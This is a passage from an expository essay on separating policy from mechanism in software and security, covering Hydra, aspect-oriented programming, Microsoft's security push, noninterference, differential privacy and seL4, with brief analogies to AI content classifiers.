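One objection to separating policy from mechanism is that every mechanism makes some policies easier to carry out than others. Gabriel makes a similar objection when he argues that reinforcement learning suits moral theories that maximize a total better than theories based on rights. Hydra provides more evidence, because everyone who used the system had to use capabilities. Wulf, Levin and Pierson conceded that someone who built a different file protection scheme on top of capabilities could never be totally unaware of the underlying mechanism.

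Hydra's capability system also made some policies difficult to implement, though the kernel didn't forbid them. One was ending an employee's permissions when they leave. Some systems keep a list of permitted users for each file, so withdrawing permission means removing a name. In Hydra, programs could pass capabilities to one another, which made withdrawing one harder. Computer scientists had worked out a remedy that added an intermediate step between the capability and the object, but Hydra didn't have it. Charging departments for what they store was also difficult, because objects in Hydra had no owners.

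I.e., the objection is correct, but it doesn't defeat the case for separation in an operating system.

A mechanism that favors some policies can still be useful if its users know which ones. Hydra's designers could list the policies their kernel favored, and programmers could plan around that bias because it didn't change from day to day. Nobody has a comparable list for a language model that interprets policies. Its developer didn't decide what "private" should mean in every case, and may learn how the model interprets the word only when somebody complains.

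Writing the policy down still helps a good deal. If the forum has no written rule and the classifier has only learned from past removals, the councilor can complain that his address is still on the site, but he can't cite a rule against it. With a written rule, he can argue that the classifier misapplied it or that it is badly drafted, and the operator can correct a drafting error the same day. The forum could also have a lawyer or an ethicist who has never trained a model write the rule. That person would still have to run sample posts through the classifier after each draft to see which ones it removed, and repeat this whenever the developer released a new version.

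## A Xerox image processor: concerns that cut across modules

Hydra's designers could put most of their scheduling code in one place, the kernel. But some decisions affect code in many modules, however programmers divide the program, so no single module can hide them from the others as Parnas wanted. Software engineers call these cross-cutting concerns. *Aspect-Oriented Programming* (Kiczales, Lamping and colleagues, 1997), from the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, explains why they arise and proposes a way to write them separately. Its main example is a program that processes black-and-white images as part of a system for reading printed text.

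### Why the loops did not follow the filters

The program passed images through filters, each of which took one or more images and produced a new one. A few primitive filters worked pixel by pixel, and programmers built the rest from these. For example, one filter found the top edges of black regions by shifting a copy of the image down one row and keeping the pixels that were black in the original but white in the copy.

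Suppose a column of five pixels runs white, black, black, black, white. A copy shifted down one pixel runs white, white, black, black, black. Only the second pixel is black in the original and white in the copy, so it is the top edge. Shifting the column up instead picks out the fourth pixel as the bottom edge. A filter for horizontal edges combines the two results.

Code written this way is easy to read, but it wastes memory and time. Each primitive filter loops over the whole image and stores a new one. Finding horizontal edges takes seven primitive filters: two shifts, two "nots", two "ands" and an "or". The program therefore creates seven images and soon discards six. A programmer can avoid most of this waste by fusing the loops, so that the program does all the "not", "and" and "or" operations on one pixel before going on to the next. The fused version creates only three images, the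 two shifted copies and the result.

The fused loop contains part of the top-edge filter, part of the bottom-edge filter and the "or" that joins them, so it doesn't correspond to any single filter. It leaves out the shifts, which loop over the image differently. Kiczales and colleagues traced the difficulty to filters and loops combining by different rules. Filters combine as a hierarchy, with larger ones made from smaller ones. Loops can combine when one passes its data directly to the other and both go through the pixels in the same way. Kiczales and colleagues define two properties as cross-cutting when they have to compose differently but programmers must still coordinate them. The programming language offered only the procedure call, which suits the hierarchy of filters, so programmers had to combine the loops by hand.

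The clean version of the real program had 768 lines. The hand-optimized version, which fused the loops and saved memory in several other ways, had 35,213. Anyone making a small change to a filter had to mentally untangle this code and then tangle it again.

The researchers instead wrote the filters in one language and the rules for saving memory in another. A program called a weaver then combined them. It built a graph of how data flowed between the primitive filters, applied the rules to fuse neighboring loops, and generated a program in C. About a dozen rules covered the five kinds of loop. The programmers had supplied the optimizations, so the weaver didn't have to discover any.

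| Version | Lines of code | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 768 | Slowest |
| Hand-optimized | 35,213 | Fastest |
| Aspect-oriented | 1,039, plus a reusable weaver of 3,520 | Over 100 times faster than the clean version, about 4 times slower than the hand-optimized one |

The aspect-oriented version also used less memory than the hand-optimized one. Kiczales and colleagues blamed its slower speed on their code generator, which didn't pack data tightly. To measure the saving, they took the length of the hand-optimized program, subtracted the 756 lines that described the filters in the new version, and divided by the 352 lines of memory-saving rules:

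(35,213 − 756) / 352 ≈ 98.

So each line of rules replaced about 98 lines of tangled code. (The two parts add up to 1,108 lines rather than 1,039, but the difference hardly affects the result.) Counting the whole weaver along with the rules lowers the figure to 9. In the group's other applications, the figure was as low as 2 even without the weaver. The method's inventors took these measurements on programs they chose, and a shorter program is not necessarily quicker to change. Kiczales and colleagues acknowledged that only a large experiment with several programmers could measure the benefit properly, and they had not run one.

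The filters also depended somewhat on the rules. The researchers had to rewrite the primitive filters with special looping commands so that the rules could recognize the loops. A programmer who wrote an ordinary loop would have produced a correct filter that the weaver couldn't fuse. The interface between the two jobs was thin, in Dijkstra's phrase, but the people writing filters still had to know about it.

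### Logging in three lines

Members of the Xerox group went on to develop AspectJ, an extension of the programming language Java. It is easier to explain with logging than with loops. Suppose a clinic's software has sixty methods, or named procedures, that open some part of a patient's record, and the clinic wants to log who uses them. In plain Java, a programmer would add a line to each of the sixty. In AspectJ, the programmer could write something like this:

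```
aspect AccessLog {
  pointcut opening(): execution(* records..*.open*(..));
  before(): opening() { Log.write(currentUser(), thisJoinPoint); }
}
```

An aspect is a module for a cross-cutting concern, in this case the log. A join point is a point in the program's execution where an aspect can intervene, such as the moment a method begins. The pointcut, on the second line, selects join points, in this case the execution of any method whose name begins with "open" in the `records` part of the program. The advice, on the third line, is the code to run at those points. Weaving combines the advice with the rest of the program. A rule that every function must record its caller would also take only a few lines as an aspect, though it would have affected every module in either version of Parnas's index program.

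Filman and Friedman, in *Aspect-Oriented Programming is Quantification and Obliviousness*, reduced the approach to statements of one form: "In programs P, whenever condition C arises, perform action A." Quantification means that one such statement can apply to many places in a program. Obliviousness means that the people who wrote those places didn't have to prepare for it or even know about it. Filman and Friedman thought a system was better the more oblivious it let programmers be. At the clinic, whoever writes the sixty-first method doesn't have to think about the log, as long as the method's name begins with "open".

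The condition can be something other than a method's name. Filman and Friedman's examples include an error occurring, one procedure running while another is still in progress, and a password check failing five times in a row. Some conditions depend on the program's internal code and others only on its public interface. Filman and Friedman expected aspects that used only the interface to be easier to reuse and maintain, because an aspect tied to a module's code can easily depend on the module author's coding tricks. Parnas made the same argument for information hiding.

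Filman and Friedman also warned that two actions can conflict. A transaction is a group of operations that must all take effect or all have no effect, so if a bank transfer fails halfway, the system has to undo the first half without leaving a trace. But a log is supposed to keep a record of the system's progress. If the log is part of the transaction, undoing the transfer also erases the record of the attempt. If the log is separate, the record remains, which means the failed transfer has had an effect. The programmer has to decide whether keeping the record matters more than leaving no trace, because neither aspect determines this.

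### The case against aspects

The computer scientist Friedrich Steimann (2006) argued in *The paradoxical success of aspect-oriented programming* that aspects defeat the purposes of modules. He observed that people valued aspects for improving the modularity and structure of code, but he thought aspects made it harder for programmers to work independently and to understand programs, and he saw no way to fix this.

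One of the clinic's programmers might rename `openScan` to `viewScan` because the method only displays a scan. She updates every call to the method, and her module passes all its tests. But the pointcut matches names that begin with "open", so the log no longer records who looks at a scan. Nothing in her module mentions the log, and the compiler gives no warning because the pointcut still matches the other fifty-nine methods. The clinic may not find out until a patient asks who has seen her scans. Conversely, if someone adds a method called `openConnection` to the same part of the program, the log fills up with entries that have nothing to do with patients. Programmers call this the fragile pointcut problem.

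A change to a method's inputs can cause the same trouble. In *Types and Modularity for Implicit Invocation with Implicit Announcement*, Steimann, Pawlitzki and colleagues gave the example of an online shop whose cart, log and invoice each have a method called `add`. The shop wants to give customers a free book with every two they buy. A programmer writes an aspect that adjusts the number of books in any `add` method that takes an item and an amount. This covers the cart and the log but not the invoice, whose method also takes the customer's name, so the shop doesn't charge for the free book.

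Later, someone decides the log should also record the customer's name. The log's method now takes three inputs, so the pointcut no longer matches it and the log stops counting the free books. Letting the pointcut match methods with an extra input would fix the log, but the pointcut would then also match the invoice, and the shop would charge customers for their free books.

Aspects can also make a method harder to understand. Advice in AspectJ can change a method's inputs or prevent the method from running. A programmer who reads the shop's code for adding two books to the cart can't tell that three will be added unless she also finds the aspect. To be sure what any method does, she has to check every aspect in the program, because advice, unlike an ordinary procedure call, doesn't appear in the code it affects.

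In slides summarizing Steimann's essay, Johan Östlund varied the condition in Filman and Friedman's formula to show how much it allows. If the condition is "whenever the program refers to an aspect", the formula describes an ordinary procedure call, and programmers know exactly where the action will happen. If the condition is "whenever a random number generator says so", they can't know. Real pointcuts lie between these two, but to a programmer who hasn't heard of an aspect, its effects may as well be random. Making them more predictable requires telling her more about the aspect, which makes it more like a procedure call.

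### What the remedies give up

One remedy is annotations, labels that programmers attach to parts of a program. The clinic's programmers could put `@PatientAccess` above each of the sixty methods, and the pointcut could select the methods with that label. The pointcut would then still select a method after it was renamed. But the programmers would no longer be oblivious, since whoever wrote the sixty-first method would have to remember the label. The sixty labels would also be scattered through the program, as the sixty lines of logging code would have been. Östlund's slides include the objection that, for a very widespread concern, the labels may be as annoying as the code they replace.

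This objection seems a little harsh. A label only marks a method as giving access to a patient's record. If the clinic later wants to log the time of day as well, or to send the log to a different computer, a programmer can change the aspect without changing any of the sixty methods. The labels keep the logging policy in one place, even though the decision about where it applies is spread over the program.

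Other remedies add an explicit interface between aspects and the rest of the program. Kiczales and Mira Mezini proposed in 2005 that a tool should show, next to each method, which aspects affect it. Steimann and colleagues pointed out that the tool can do this only after someone has assembled the whole program, so it is of little use to two teams who want to agree on an interface and then work separately. With "open modules", each module declares which of its join points are available to aspects. The module's author then knows what to preserve, but the pointcuts may still need rewriting when the module changes. A third group, which included Sullivan and Griswold from the study of Parnas's index program, proposed design rules that programmers would follow to keep pointcuts working, though a compiler can't enforce most of them.

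A program can also do without pointcuts. In a drawing program described in *Implicit Invocation*, every method that moves a point announces that the point has changed, and the code that updates the screen responds. The methods don't have to refer to the code that responds, but the announcements are scattered across the program.

By 2010 Steimann and his colleagues had their own remedy, which required each class, a unit of a Java program, to declare the kinds of event that aspects could respond to, and each aspect to declare the kinds it used. They rewrote two medium-sized programs this way and found that the extra declarations were not excessive. But they conceded that their method only kept the code for different concerns from becoming tangled, and that the declarations were still scattered. Every remedy except Kiczales and Mezini's that makes aspects safer for the rest of the program requires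 the programmers who write the rest to know more about aspects. Kiczales and Mezini's remedy gives them the information too late to plan with.

### Experiments with programmers

Two controlled experiments with computer science students, published in 2018, compared AspectJ with plain Java. Both used Telecom, a small telephone simulator that AspectJ's distributors supply to demonstrate the language.

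In the first, 35 students each received a printout of the program in one of the two languages and a copy of its output with the lines out of order and six values missing. They had to correct the output by working out what the program did. The AspectJ group took 63 minutes on average, 29% longer than the Java group's 49. The two groups were about equally accurate.

In the second experiment, 24 students who already knew Telecom added two features, free calls to a chosen friend and free seconds earned by receiving long-distance calls. The Java group made more than twice as many changes to the code as the AspectJ group. (Writing a new method counted as two changes, one for adding it empty and one for filling it in.) The Java group was slightly faster, at 84 minutes against 93, but that difference could be due to chance. AspectJ therefore made the program harder to understand but easier to change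 in one respect, the number of changes needed.

The first experiment probably made AspectJ look worse, both because the students had used Java for years but had spent about twelve hours learning AspectJ, and because they read the program on paper, without the editing software that can show programmers where aspects apply. In the second experiment, the rules forbade students to alter existing modules, so the Java group had to write extra classes instead. Programmers at work would usually edit the old code, so the saving from AspectJ would probably be smaller.

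In an earlier trial, *An exploratory study of the effect of aspect-oriented programming on maintainability*, Bartsch and Harrison (2008) gave 11 professionals maintenance tasks on a shopping program written in either Java or AspectJ. The Java group generally answered questions about the program faster, and the two versions seemed equally hard to modify. None of the differences was statistically significant, and with so few people the trial could easily have missed a large effect in either direction. All three experiments used small programs, where a programmer can find sixty logging lines without much trouble, so aspects might do better in a program with thousands of files.

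### Naming the places in advance

Aspects did not replace ordinary programming, as some enthusiasts had expected. According to an answer in a programmers' forum thread, *What ever happened to aspect oriented programming*, the many early attempts merged into two significant projects for Java, AspectJ and Spring AOP. Users of Spring, a framework for business software, commonly encounter aspects when they handle transactions. When a developer writes `@Transactional` above a method that transfers money, Spring starts a transaction before the method runs, makes the changes permanent if it succeeds, and normally undoes them if it fails with an unexpected error. Developers can use the same mechanism to log calls or check permissions.

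This is the annotated kind of aspect, so its users have given up obliviousness. They also have to understand some of the machinery, which makes it a leaky abstraction in Spolsky's sense. By default, Spring intercepts only calls that come from outside an object. If one method calls another method of the same object, the second method runs without a new transaction, even if it has the label. A transfer that fails halfway can then leave the money missing from both accounts.

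Transactions and logging suit aspects because programmers can name in advance the points where they apply. Programmers at a bank know which methods move money, and those at a clinic know which methods open a record. Even Filman and Friedman's rule about passwords depends on something a program can count.

An AI company can name some of the points where harm might occur. If every chatbot answer passes through the same piece of code before reaching the user, a programmer can add a check there without changing anything else. In Filman and Friedman's formula, the condition is then "whenever the chatbot answers", which is easy to state, but the action is now the difficult part because it requires deciding whether the answer is harmful.

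A programmer could try to put harm in the condition instead, but would have to describe it in terms that a program can match, such as a count of five failed passwords. Suppose a user asks for a polite letter from a bank's fraud department, then for reasons why a customer might need to move savings quickly, and then for tips on speaking clearly to people who are hard of hearing. Each request has many innocent uses, and a bank employee might make all three. Together they could also help someone defraud pensioners over the telephone. Nobody can list in advance all the sequences of requests that together enable fraud.

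Some researchers on aspects hoped to solve a simpler version of this problem with pointcuts that matched code by its meaning instead of its method names. The clinic could then log every method that "reveals something about a patient", whatever its name. Östlund replied bluntly in a set of slides that this would require automatic program understanding, which would make aspects and every other programming technique obsolete. Classifiers such as gpt-oss-safeguard now offer an imperfect form of automatic understanding. They make a condition such as "helps someone commit fraud" usable, though harder to check than a pointcut. Someone at the clinic can read through the sixty methods that its pointcut matches and look for mistakes, but an AI company can check only a sample of the answers that its classifier would block, because most of them don't exist yet.

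## Microsoft's 2002 security push: adding security and privacy late

A mistake in almost any part of Windows could let an attacker in, so nobody at Microsoft could list the vulnerable places the way the clinic's programmers could list every method that opened a patient's record. The buffer overrun was a typical mistake of the period. A program sets aside room for 100 characters, an attacker sends it 500, and the extra characters overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which can let the attacker take control of the program. A picture viewer can contain this flaw as easily as a password checker can. In January 2002 Bill Gates told the whole company to deal with such problems, when programmers had already written most of the next server version of Windows.

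### Stopping work on Windows

The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reprinted Gates's memo in full. Gates acknowledged that Microsoft had attracted customers by adding features, and wrote that when features and security conflicted, "we need to choose security." He likewise told staff that if a feature might compromise someone's privacy, they had to solve that problem first.

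Many observers were skeptical. Dan Kusnetzky, an analyst at the research firm IDC, said in *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002) that Microsoft had been patching individual programs instead of reconsidering the architecture that left them open to attack.

Microsoft then stopped most of its work on Windows. The Windows team spent two months analyzing its designs, code and documentation, according to Howard and Lipner's *Inside the Windows security push* (2003). Thurrott's *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security* (2002) put the halt at 10 to 12 weeks and noted that it also delayed updates to two existing versions. Most of the company's developers took a course in secure programming, which lasted a month, according to RCPmag's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003).

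Steve Lipner, Microsoft's director of security assurance, told DevX that his group tried to make sure the code in general did not contain vulnerabilities, while another team of Windows developers added security features. A specialist team can build a login screen or an encryption tool as a module, but avoiding buffer overruns can't be confined to a module because everyone who writes code has to do it.

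Microsoft later turned the push into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle, which it launched in July 2004 according to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, described how it worked:

1. When a team starts planning a product, the central security team assigns it an adviser, known inside the company as a "security buddy".
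2. During design, the product team goes through the product component by component, listing what an attacker might want and how he might reach it. Microsoft calls this threat modeling.
3. While writing the code, the team scans it with automatic tools, reviews it by hand and feeds it deliberately malformed input.
4. Once the product is functionally complete, the team holds a security push of its own, which also covers old code carried over from earlier versions.
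5. Two to six months before completion, the central team reviews the product independently and reports on how well it is likely to withstand attack.

Microsoft kept the central team small so that responsibility for security would stay with the product teams. The adviser helped a team solve its problems but did not solve them for it. All engineers whose software came under the process had to take yearly training. Lipner and Howard also argued plainly against relying on a test at the end. If hired attackers found many flaws during the final review, they wrote, the team should fix them and also redo the earlier work that should have prevented them.

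The 2002 push came too late for most of these steps. Lipner and Howard wrote that it compressed work that belonged in several stages of development into a short period, and that it would have been much harder without support from top management. The push began after the code was written only because of when Gates acted. But they decided that a review at that point was worth keeping, because the review covers the finished product, including its old code.

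### Counting the bulletins

Lipner presented the results at a conference in December 2004, mainly as counts of security bulletins, the public notices in which Microsoft describes flaws and supplies fixes. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* reported totals of 62 for Windows 2000, which Microsoft had developed without the new process, and 24 for Windows Server 2003. Microsoft also counted only the bulletins it rated critical or important in each product's first 320 days on sale, and published figures of 40 for Windows 2000 and 9 for Windows Server 2003.

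Chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 40 to 9. It's much harder to say how much of the fall was due to the push, because the two products differed in other ways. Windows Server 2003 inherited a lot of code from its predecessors, and outsiders had already spent three years finding flaws in them. The number of bulletins also depends on how many people are looking for flaws, which depends on how many customers have installed the product.

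The final review had also changed which features were on by default. A flaw in a feature that is switched off does less harm and may get a lower rating, but it is still there. Lipner and Howard reported that the web server in Windows Server 2003 needed only one bulletin in two years, for a component that Microsoft did not install by default. Customers were better off, but the bulletin count doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better code.

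Microsoft was also judging its own work. It had no four-level severity scale when it released Windows 2000, so its staff later rated the old bulletins by the new rules, as Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) explains. This was fairer than comparing ratings from two scales, but the raters knew which product each bulletin concerned.

Lipner and Howard also made a comparison that avoids some of these problems by keeping the product the same. Microsoft held security pushes for its database and mail servers before releasing a service pack, a collection of fixes, for each. Lipner and Howard compared the number of bulletins issued in equal periods before and after, 24 months for the database and 18 for the mail server. However, people tend to find the easiest flaws first, so the number of bulletins might have fallen even without a push.

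They wrote that it was "premature" to make conclusive claims, though they considered the results encouraging. Howard later defended the counts in an article for Microsoft, arguing that people could debate their merits but had no other concrete measure. More persuasive evidence came from Windows XP Service Pack 2. While it was in development, outside researchers reported flaws in earlier versions, and Microsoft found that changes it had already planned would have blocked a significant number of them. This was a fairer test because the researchers had chosen the flaws without knowing about the changes, although Microsoft again assessed the results itself.

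Most customers had to wait to benefit from the push, even if it worked as well as Microsoft hoped. MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003) predicted that server systems built under the new approach would take several years to make up even half of those in use. The night before Windows Server 2003 went on sale, Microsoft issued two critical bulletins for the software its customers already had.

### Why a late guard misses a door

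In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder compared a protected object to something behind an impenetrable wall with one door and a guard. Two of their eight design principles explain much of the difficulty of adding security late. Complete mediation requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized, and economy of mechanism requires the design to be as simple and small as possible.

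Suppose a firm's payroll program lets all users see everyone's salary, and the firm decides that managers should see only the salaries of their own staff. The program shows salaries on a screen, prints them in reports, exports them to spreadsheets and returns them in searches. A programmer adds a check to each of these four features. But when the program crashes, it writes the record it was working on, including the salary, to an error file that anyone can read. Saltzer and Schroeder stressed that complete mediation has to cover recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation.

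The firm may not discover the salaries in the error file for years. If the programmer had blocked managers from seeing their own staff's salaries, the managers would have complained the same day. But nobody complains about being able to see too much, and people doing their ordinary work have no reason to look for salaries in an error file. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms to be small because normal use doesn't reveal their flaws, so someone has to inspect them line by line. The programmer has now written four checks, and an inspector has to read all four and then search the rest of the program for any other route to the salaries.

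If the designers had thought about salaries at the start, they could have put one guard in front of the salary file and made every other part of the program go through it. A programmer can still make this change later, but only by altering every part that now reads the file directly, which the four quick checks were meant to avoid. The system may also store the results of checks to save time. If a manager moves to another department at ten o'clock, a result stored at nine would still let her see her old staff's salaries.

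Starting early doesn't make security easy. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that even systems designed with security as an important objective had flaws that let people bypass the controls. They attributed this to the negative nature of the requirement. Someone can show that a program prints a report by printing one, but showing that nobody can access a salary without permission requires thinking of every way they might try.

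### Secrets that leak when systems are connected

Attackers often concentrate on the places where products meet. Microsoft's testers did too, and eWeek's *Securing Windows Server 2003* quotes an explanation: "Integration is a source of complexity, complexity is a source of vulnerability". Better inspection would catch many of the flaws in these places, but computer scientists have also proved that two systems that each leak nothing on their own can still leak secrets when connected.

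Their definition of keeping a secret is called noninterference. A system has this property if the actions of people with high clearances never affect what people with low clearances see. UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) illustrates it with a machine that stores two bits. Heidi has a high clearance, while Lucy has a low one and sees only the second bit. The command "xor1" flips both bits, and "xor0" leaves them alone. The bits start at 0 and 1. Heidi enters xor0, Lucy enters xor1 and Heidi enters xor1, so the two flips cancel out and Lucy's bit ends at 1. The test for interference is to delete Heidi's commands and run the machine again. Only Lucy's flip then happens, and her bit ends at 0. Heidi's actions therefore affect what Lucy sees, so the machine lacks noninterference.

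For systems that behave partly at random, the test is whether everything an outsider sees would still have been possible if the secret inputs had been different. In *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988), Daryl McCullough studied what happens when people connect systems that pass this test. In a simple version of the problem, two offices, Legal and Audit, handle confidential memos. At noon each office posts a public notice stating whether the total number of memos it has sent and received that morning is odd or even. Each office also sends a random number of dummy memos, which are equally likely to make its total odd or even, so an outsider who sees "odd" on Legal's notice learns nothing about how many memos Legal received.

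Then the firm connects the offices, so that each sends all its memos to the other. The only other memos come from the chief executive, who writes to Legal. A memo between the offices adds one to both totals, but a memo from the chief executive adds one only to Legal's. If Legal sends four memos and Audit sends three, both totals are seven and both notices read "odd". If the chief executive has also sent one, Legal's total is eight and its notice reads "even". So if she sends one memo when a merger is going ahead and none when it isn't, anyone who reads both notices can tell whether there will be a merger, even though each office is still following its own rules correctly.

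The dummies protected each office because outsiders couldn't tell how many there were. Once both notices counted the same dummies, comparing the notices canceled them out. If Audit had sent its memos to a third office instead of back to Legal, Audit's dummies would have affected only its own notice, and the comparison would have revealed nothing. The same difference applies to systems in general. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved when systems are connected without feedback, meaning that nothing flows back from the second system to the first. They also gave a way to preserve noninterference when connecting systems with feedback.

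Ordinary testing is unlikely to find this kind of leak because a single run of the program is not enough to reveal it. Some security rules, such as "never write to the network after reading a file", apply to each run separately, so a record of one run can show a violation. But under noninterference, whether a run is acceptable depends on which other runs are possible. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) made this distinction precise in *Hyperproperties*, where they call a property of the whole set of possible runs a hyperproperty.

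Their example is a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing unpredictably. Someone who sees a 1 can't conclude anything about the secret, because the possible outputs are the same whatever it is. A programmer then replaces the system with one that always outputs the secret bit. The new version reveals the secret every time, but a tester who examined its runs one by one would find nothing the old system couldn't have done, because every run of the new version was also a possible run of the old one.

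The runs that the programmer removed had kept the old system secure. Connecting the two offices has a similar effect. While they were separate, Legal's notice could say "odd" and Audit's "even" on a morning when the chief executive had written to nobody. Once they are connected, this can no longer happen, so an outsider who sees different notices can conclude that the chief executive has written to someone.

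This is awkward for information hiding, which leaves a module's author free to change anything the interface doesn't specify. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, considered a system that takes in a set of integers and returns them in some order. If the specification leaves the order open, a programmer can make the order depend on secret input and still return the right integers. Secrecy can therefore depend on choices the specification leaves to the programmer.

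Researchers have found stricter properties that still hold when systems are connected. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one called restrictiveness and shows that connecting restrictive systems produces a restrictive whole. McLean proposed a simpler one, separability, under which the secret and public sides of a system behave like two unconnected machines. Separability holds even when connected systems feed their outputs back to each other, but it stops the secret side from responding to public information, so an analyst with a high clearance couldn't use the system to look up a public report.

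Rafnsson and Sabelfeld showed in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that two systems can each satisfy the version of noninterference that several programming tools enforce, yet form an insecure system when they run side by side. A firm that buys two such systems, each with a valid certificate, would still need someone to analyze the combination.

### What two averages reveal

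Privacy can fail in the same way. Suppose a firm publishes the average salary of its ten staff, £50,000, and a separate report gives the average for the nine who work in the main office, £48,000. Ann is the only one who works elsewhere. All ten salaries total £500,000 and the nine in the main office total £432,000, so Ann earns £68,000. Neither average reveals anyone's salary on its own, so a reviewer who looked at one report at a time could reasonably approve both. A classifier that checks a chatbot's answers one at a time could make the same mistake.

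In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder noted that if a system let users see statistics about a file of salaries but no individual salary, people might still work out individual facts from the statistics. They left the subject to other researchers. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry and colleagues published the definition now called differential privacy, which makes it possible to add up the privacy loss from many releases of statistics.

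The idea is to add random noise to each published figure, so that it would have been almost as likely to come out the same if any one person's data had been different. Let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ only in one person's entry. A method M of publishing statistics has differential privacy at level ε if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S].

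A smaller ε means more privacy. Suppose a rival already knows everyone else's salary and thinks Ann is equally likely to earn £50,000 or £68,000. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so one release can shift the odds from 1:1 to at most 1.105:1. The rival could then be at most about 52.5% sure of either figure.

To achieve this, the firm first works out how much one person can change the result. If salaries range from £0 to £100,000, changing Ann's salary changes the total by at most £100,000. The firm then adds noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, whose typical size is £100,000 divided by ε. At ε = 1, this moves the total by about £100,000 on average, and the average of ten salaries by about £10,000. Anyone who subtracts one noisy total from the other will get a useless estimate of Ann's salary. The firm's average is not very useful either, but with 10,000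 staff the same noise would move it by only about £10, so the method suits large groups much better than small ones.

Several releases together cost more privacy than one. Suppose the firm publishes k figures, each at level ε and each with fresh noise. The probability of a particular series of results is the product of the probabilities of the separate results. Changing Ann's data can multiply each of these by at most e^ε, so it can multiply the product by at most

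e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(kε).

The k releases together therefore have differential privacy at level kε. With 50 releases at ε = 0.1, the total is 5, and e^5 is about 148. In the worst case, the rival's odds could go from 1:1 to 148:1, which is more than 99% certainty. Mathematicians have proved tighter limits for large numbers of releases if the firm accepts a small chance that the limit fails. Even so, if the firm answers the same question 100 times with fresh noise, anyone can average the answers and remove most of the noise.

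Suppose the personnel and finance departments each publish 25 of the 50 figures. Each department knows that it has used 2.5, but neither knows that the total is 5. Someone has to keep a running total for the whole firm and refuse further releases once it reaches the limit. The US Census Bureau kept such a total for the 2020 census and decided centrally how much of the limit each group of tables could use.

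Such an account makes privacy behave more like the extension lead's current limit than like the heater and the curtain, but it covers only releases that follow the rules. If Ann's manager mentions the exact average in a newsletter, no finite ε bounds the resulting privacy loss.

### Separate parts that work

Security engineers do use separate components successfully. In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data or devices. He required it to be tamperproof, to run on every attempt and to be small enough to analyze and test completely. The last two requirements closely resemble Saltzer and Schroeder's principles of complete mediation and economy of mechanism. The guard in front of the salary file would be a reference monitor if programs had no other way to reach the file.

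Researchers have formally verified a component that small, the seL4 kernel. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as its specification requires. The proof and its tools took about 20 person-years. Like Hydra, seL4 controls access with capabilities, and researchers later proved that it can enforce a form of noninterference between programs. The proofs assume that the hardware works correctly and don't cover timing leaks, such as those behind Spectre.

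In a US military research program, engineers moved the existing software of an autonomous helicopter onto seL4 piece by piece, keeping much of the old code. A team of professional attackers was then given control of one of the less trusted parts and couldn't break out of it. The old code in that part might have been full of flaws, but the kernel kept them from affecting the rest of the system. This is fairly strong evidence that security can sometimes be added later. The engineers still had to decide which parts needed to communicate and divide up the old software accordingly, and the kernel couldn't have fixed a flaw in the flight controls themselves.

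Encryption is another successful late addition. The first websites sent everything as readable text. In the mid-1990s Netscape, which made a popular web browser, introduced a layer of encryption between the web's existing protocol and the network. Websites could use it without redesigning their pages, and its successor now protects most web traffic. Encryption could be added late because its job was well defined. It had to keep anyone between two computers from reading or altering the messages they exchanged, and it could do this without knowing what the messages meant.

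The encryption layer hid what people sent but not how much they sent, which became a weakness when messages were also compressed. Compression shortens a message by replacing repeated text with a reference to its first appearance. In 2012 Juliano Rizzo and Thai Duong demonstrated an attack called CRIME that exploited this combination. The attacker makes a victim's browser send a guess at a secret, such as the code that keeps her logged in to her bank, in the same message as the secret itself. A correct guess repeats part of the secret, so the compressed message is slightly shorter. By measuring the length of each message, the attacker can work out the code one character at a time. Browser makers then turned off that form of compression.

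Reference monitors and encryption work well when everything passes through them and they receive all the information they need. A guard on the salary file can check who is requesting access and to which file. But it needs a record of what the firm has published to detect that a permitted average, combined with a figure from last month, would reveal an employee's salary.

### A legal duty to design protection in

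European law now regulates when privacy is added to a system. Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, requires organizations to build in data protection both when they decide how to process personal data and while they process it. By default, they may use only the data they need for each specific purpose. The measures required depend on their cost, the risk and the state of the art. The duty falls on the organization that decides why and how to use the data, even if it bought its software from another company.

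The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to assess the security risks of their products and take them into account from planning through to maintenance, as Microsoft's process required of its own teams. It covers most products with digital elements that can connect to a device or network, from door locks to operating systems. The Act came into force in December 2024. Under the timetable in the Act as adopted, manufacturers have had to report serious incidents and actively exploited flaws since September 11, 2026, and the main design requirements apply from December 11, 2027.

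The Act also requires manufacturers to take care that components they buy from others don't make their product insecure. This makes somebody responsible for how components are combined within a product, but customers combine products too. A hotel might connect one company's door locks to another company's heating, so that a room warms up when the guest comes in. The lock's record of arrivals is kept secret, but room temperatures normally don't need to be. If a screen in the lobby shows the temperature of every room, anyone there can tell which guests are out.

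## Mars Polar Lander: safety as a property of the whole

NASA probably lost Mars Polar Lander to a combination of parts that each worked, as with the hotel's locks and heating. The spacecraft reached Mars on December 3, 1999, and turned to enter the atmosphere, which pointed its antenna away from Earth, as planned. It was due to transmit from the surface a little over half an hour later, but no signal came.

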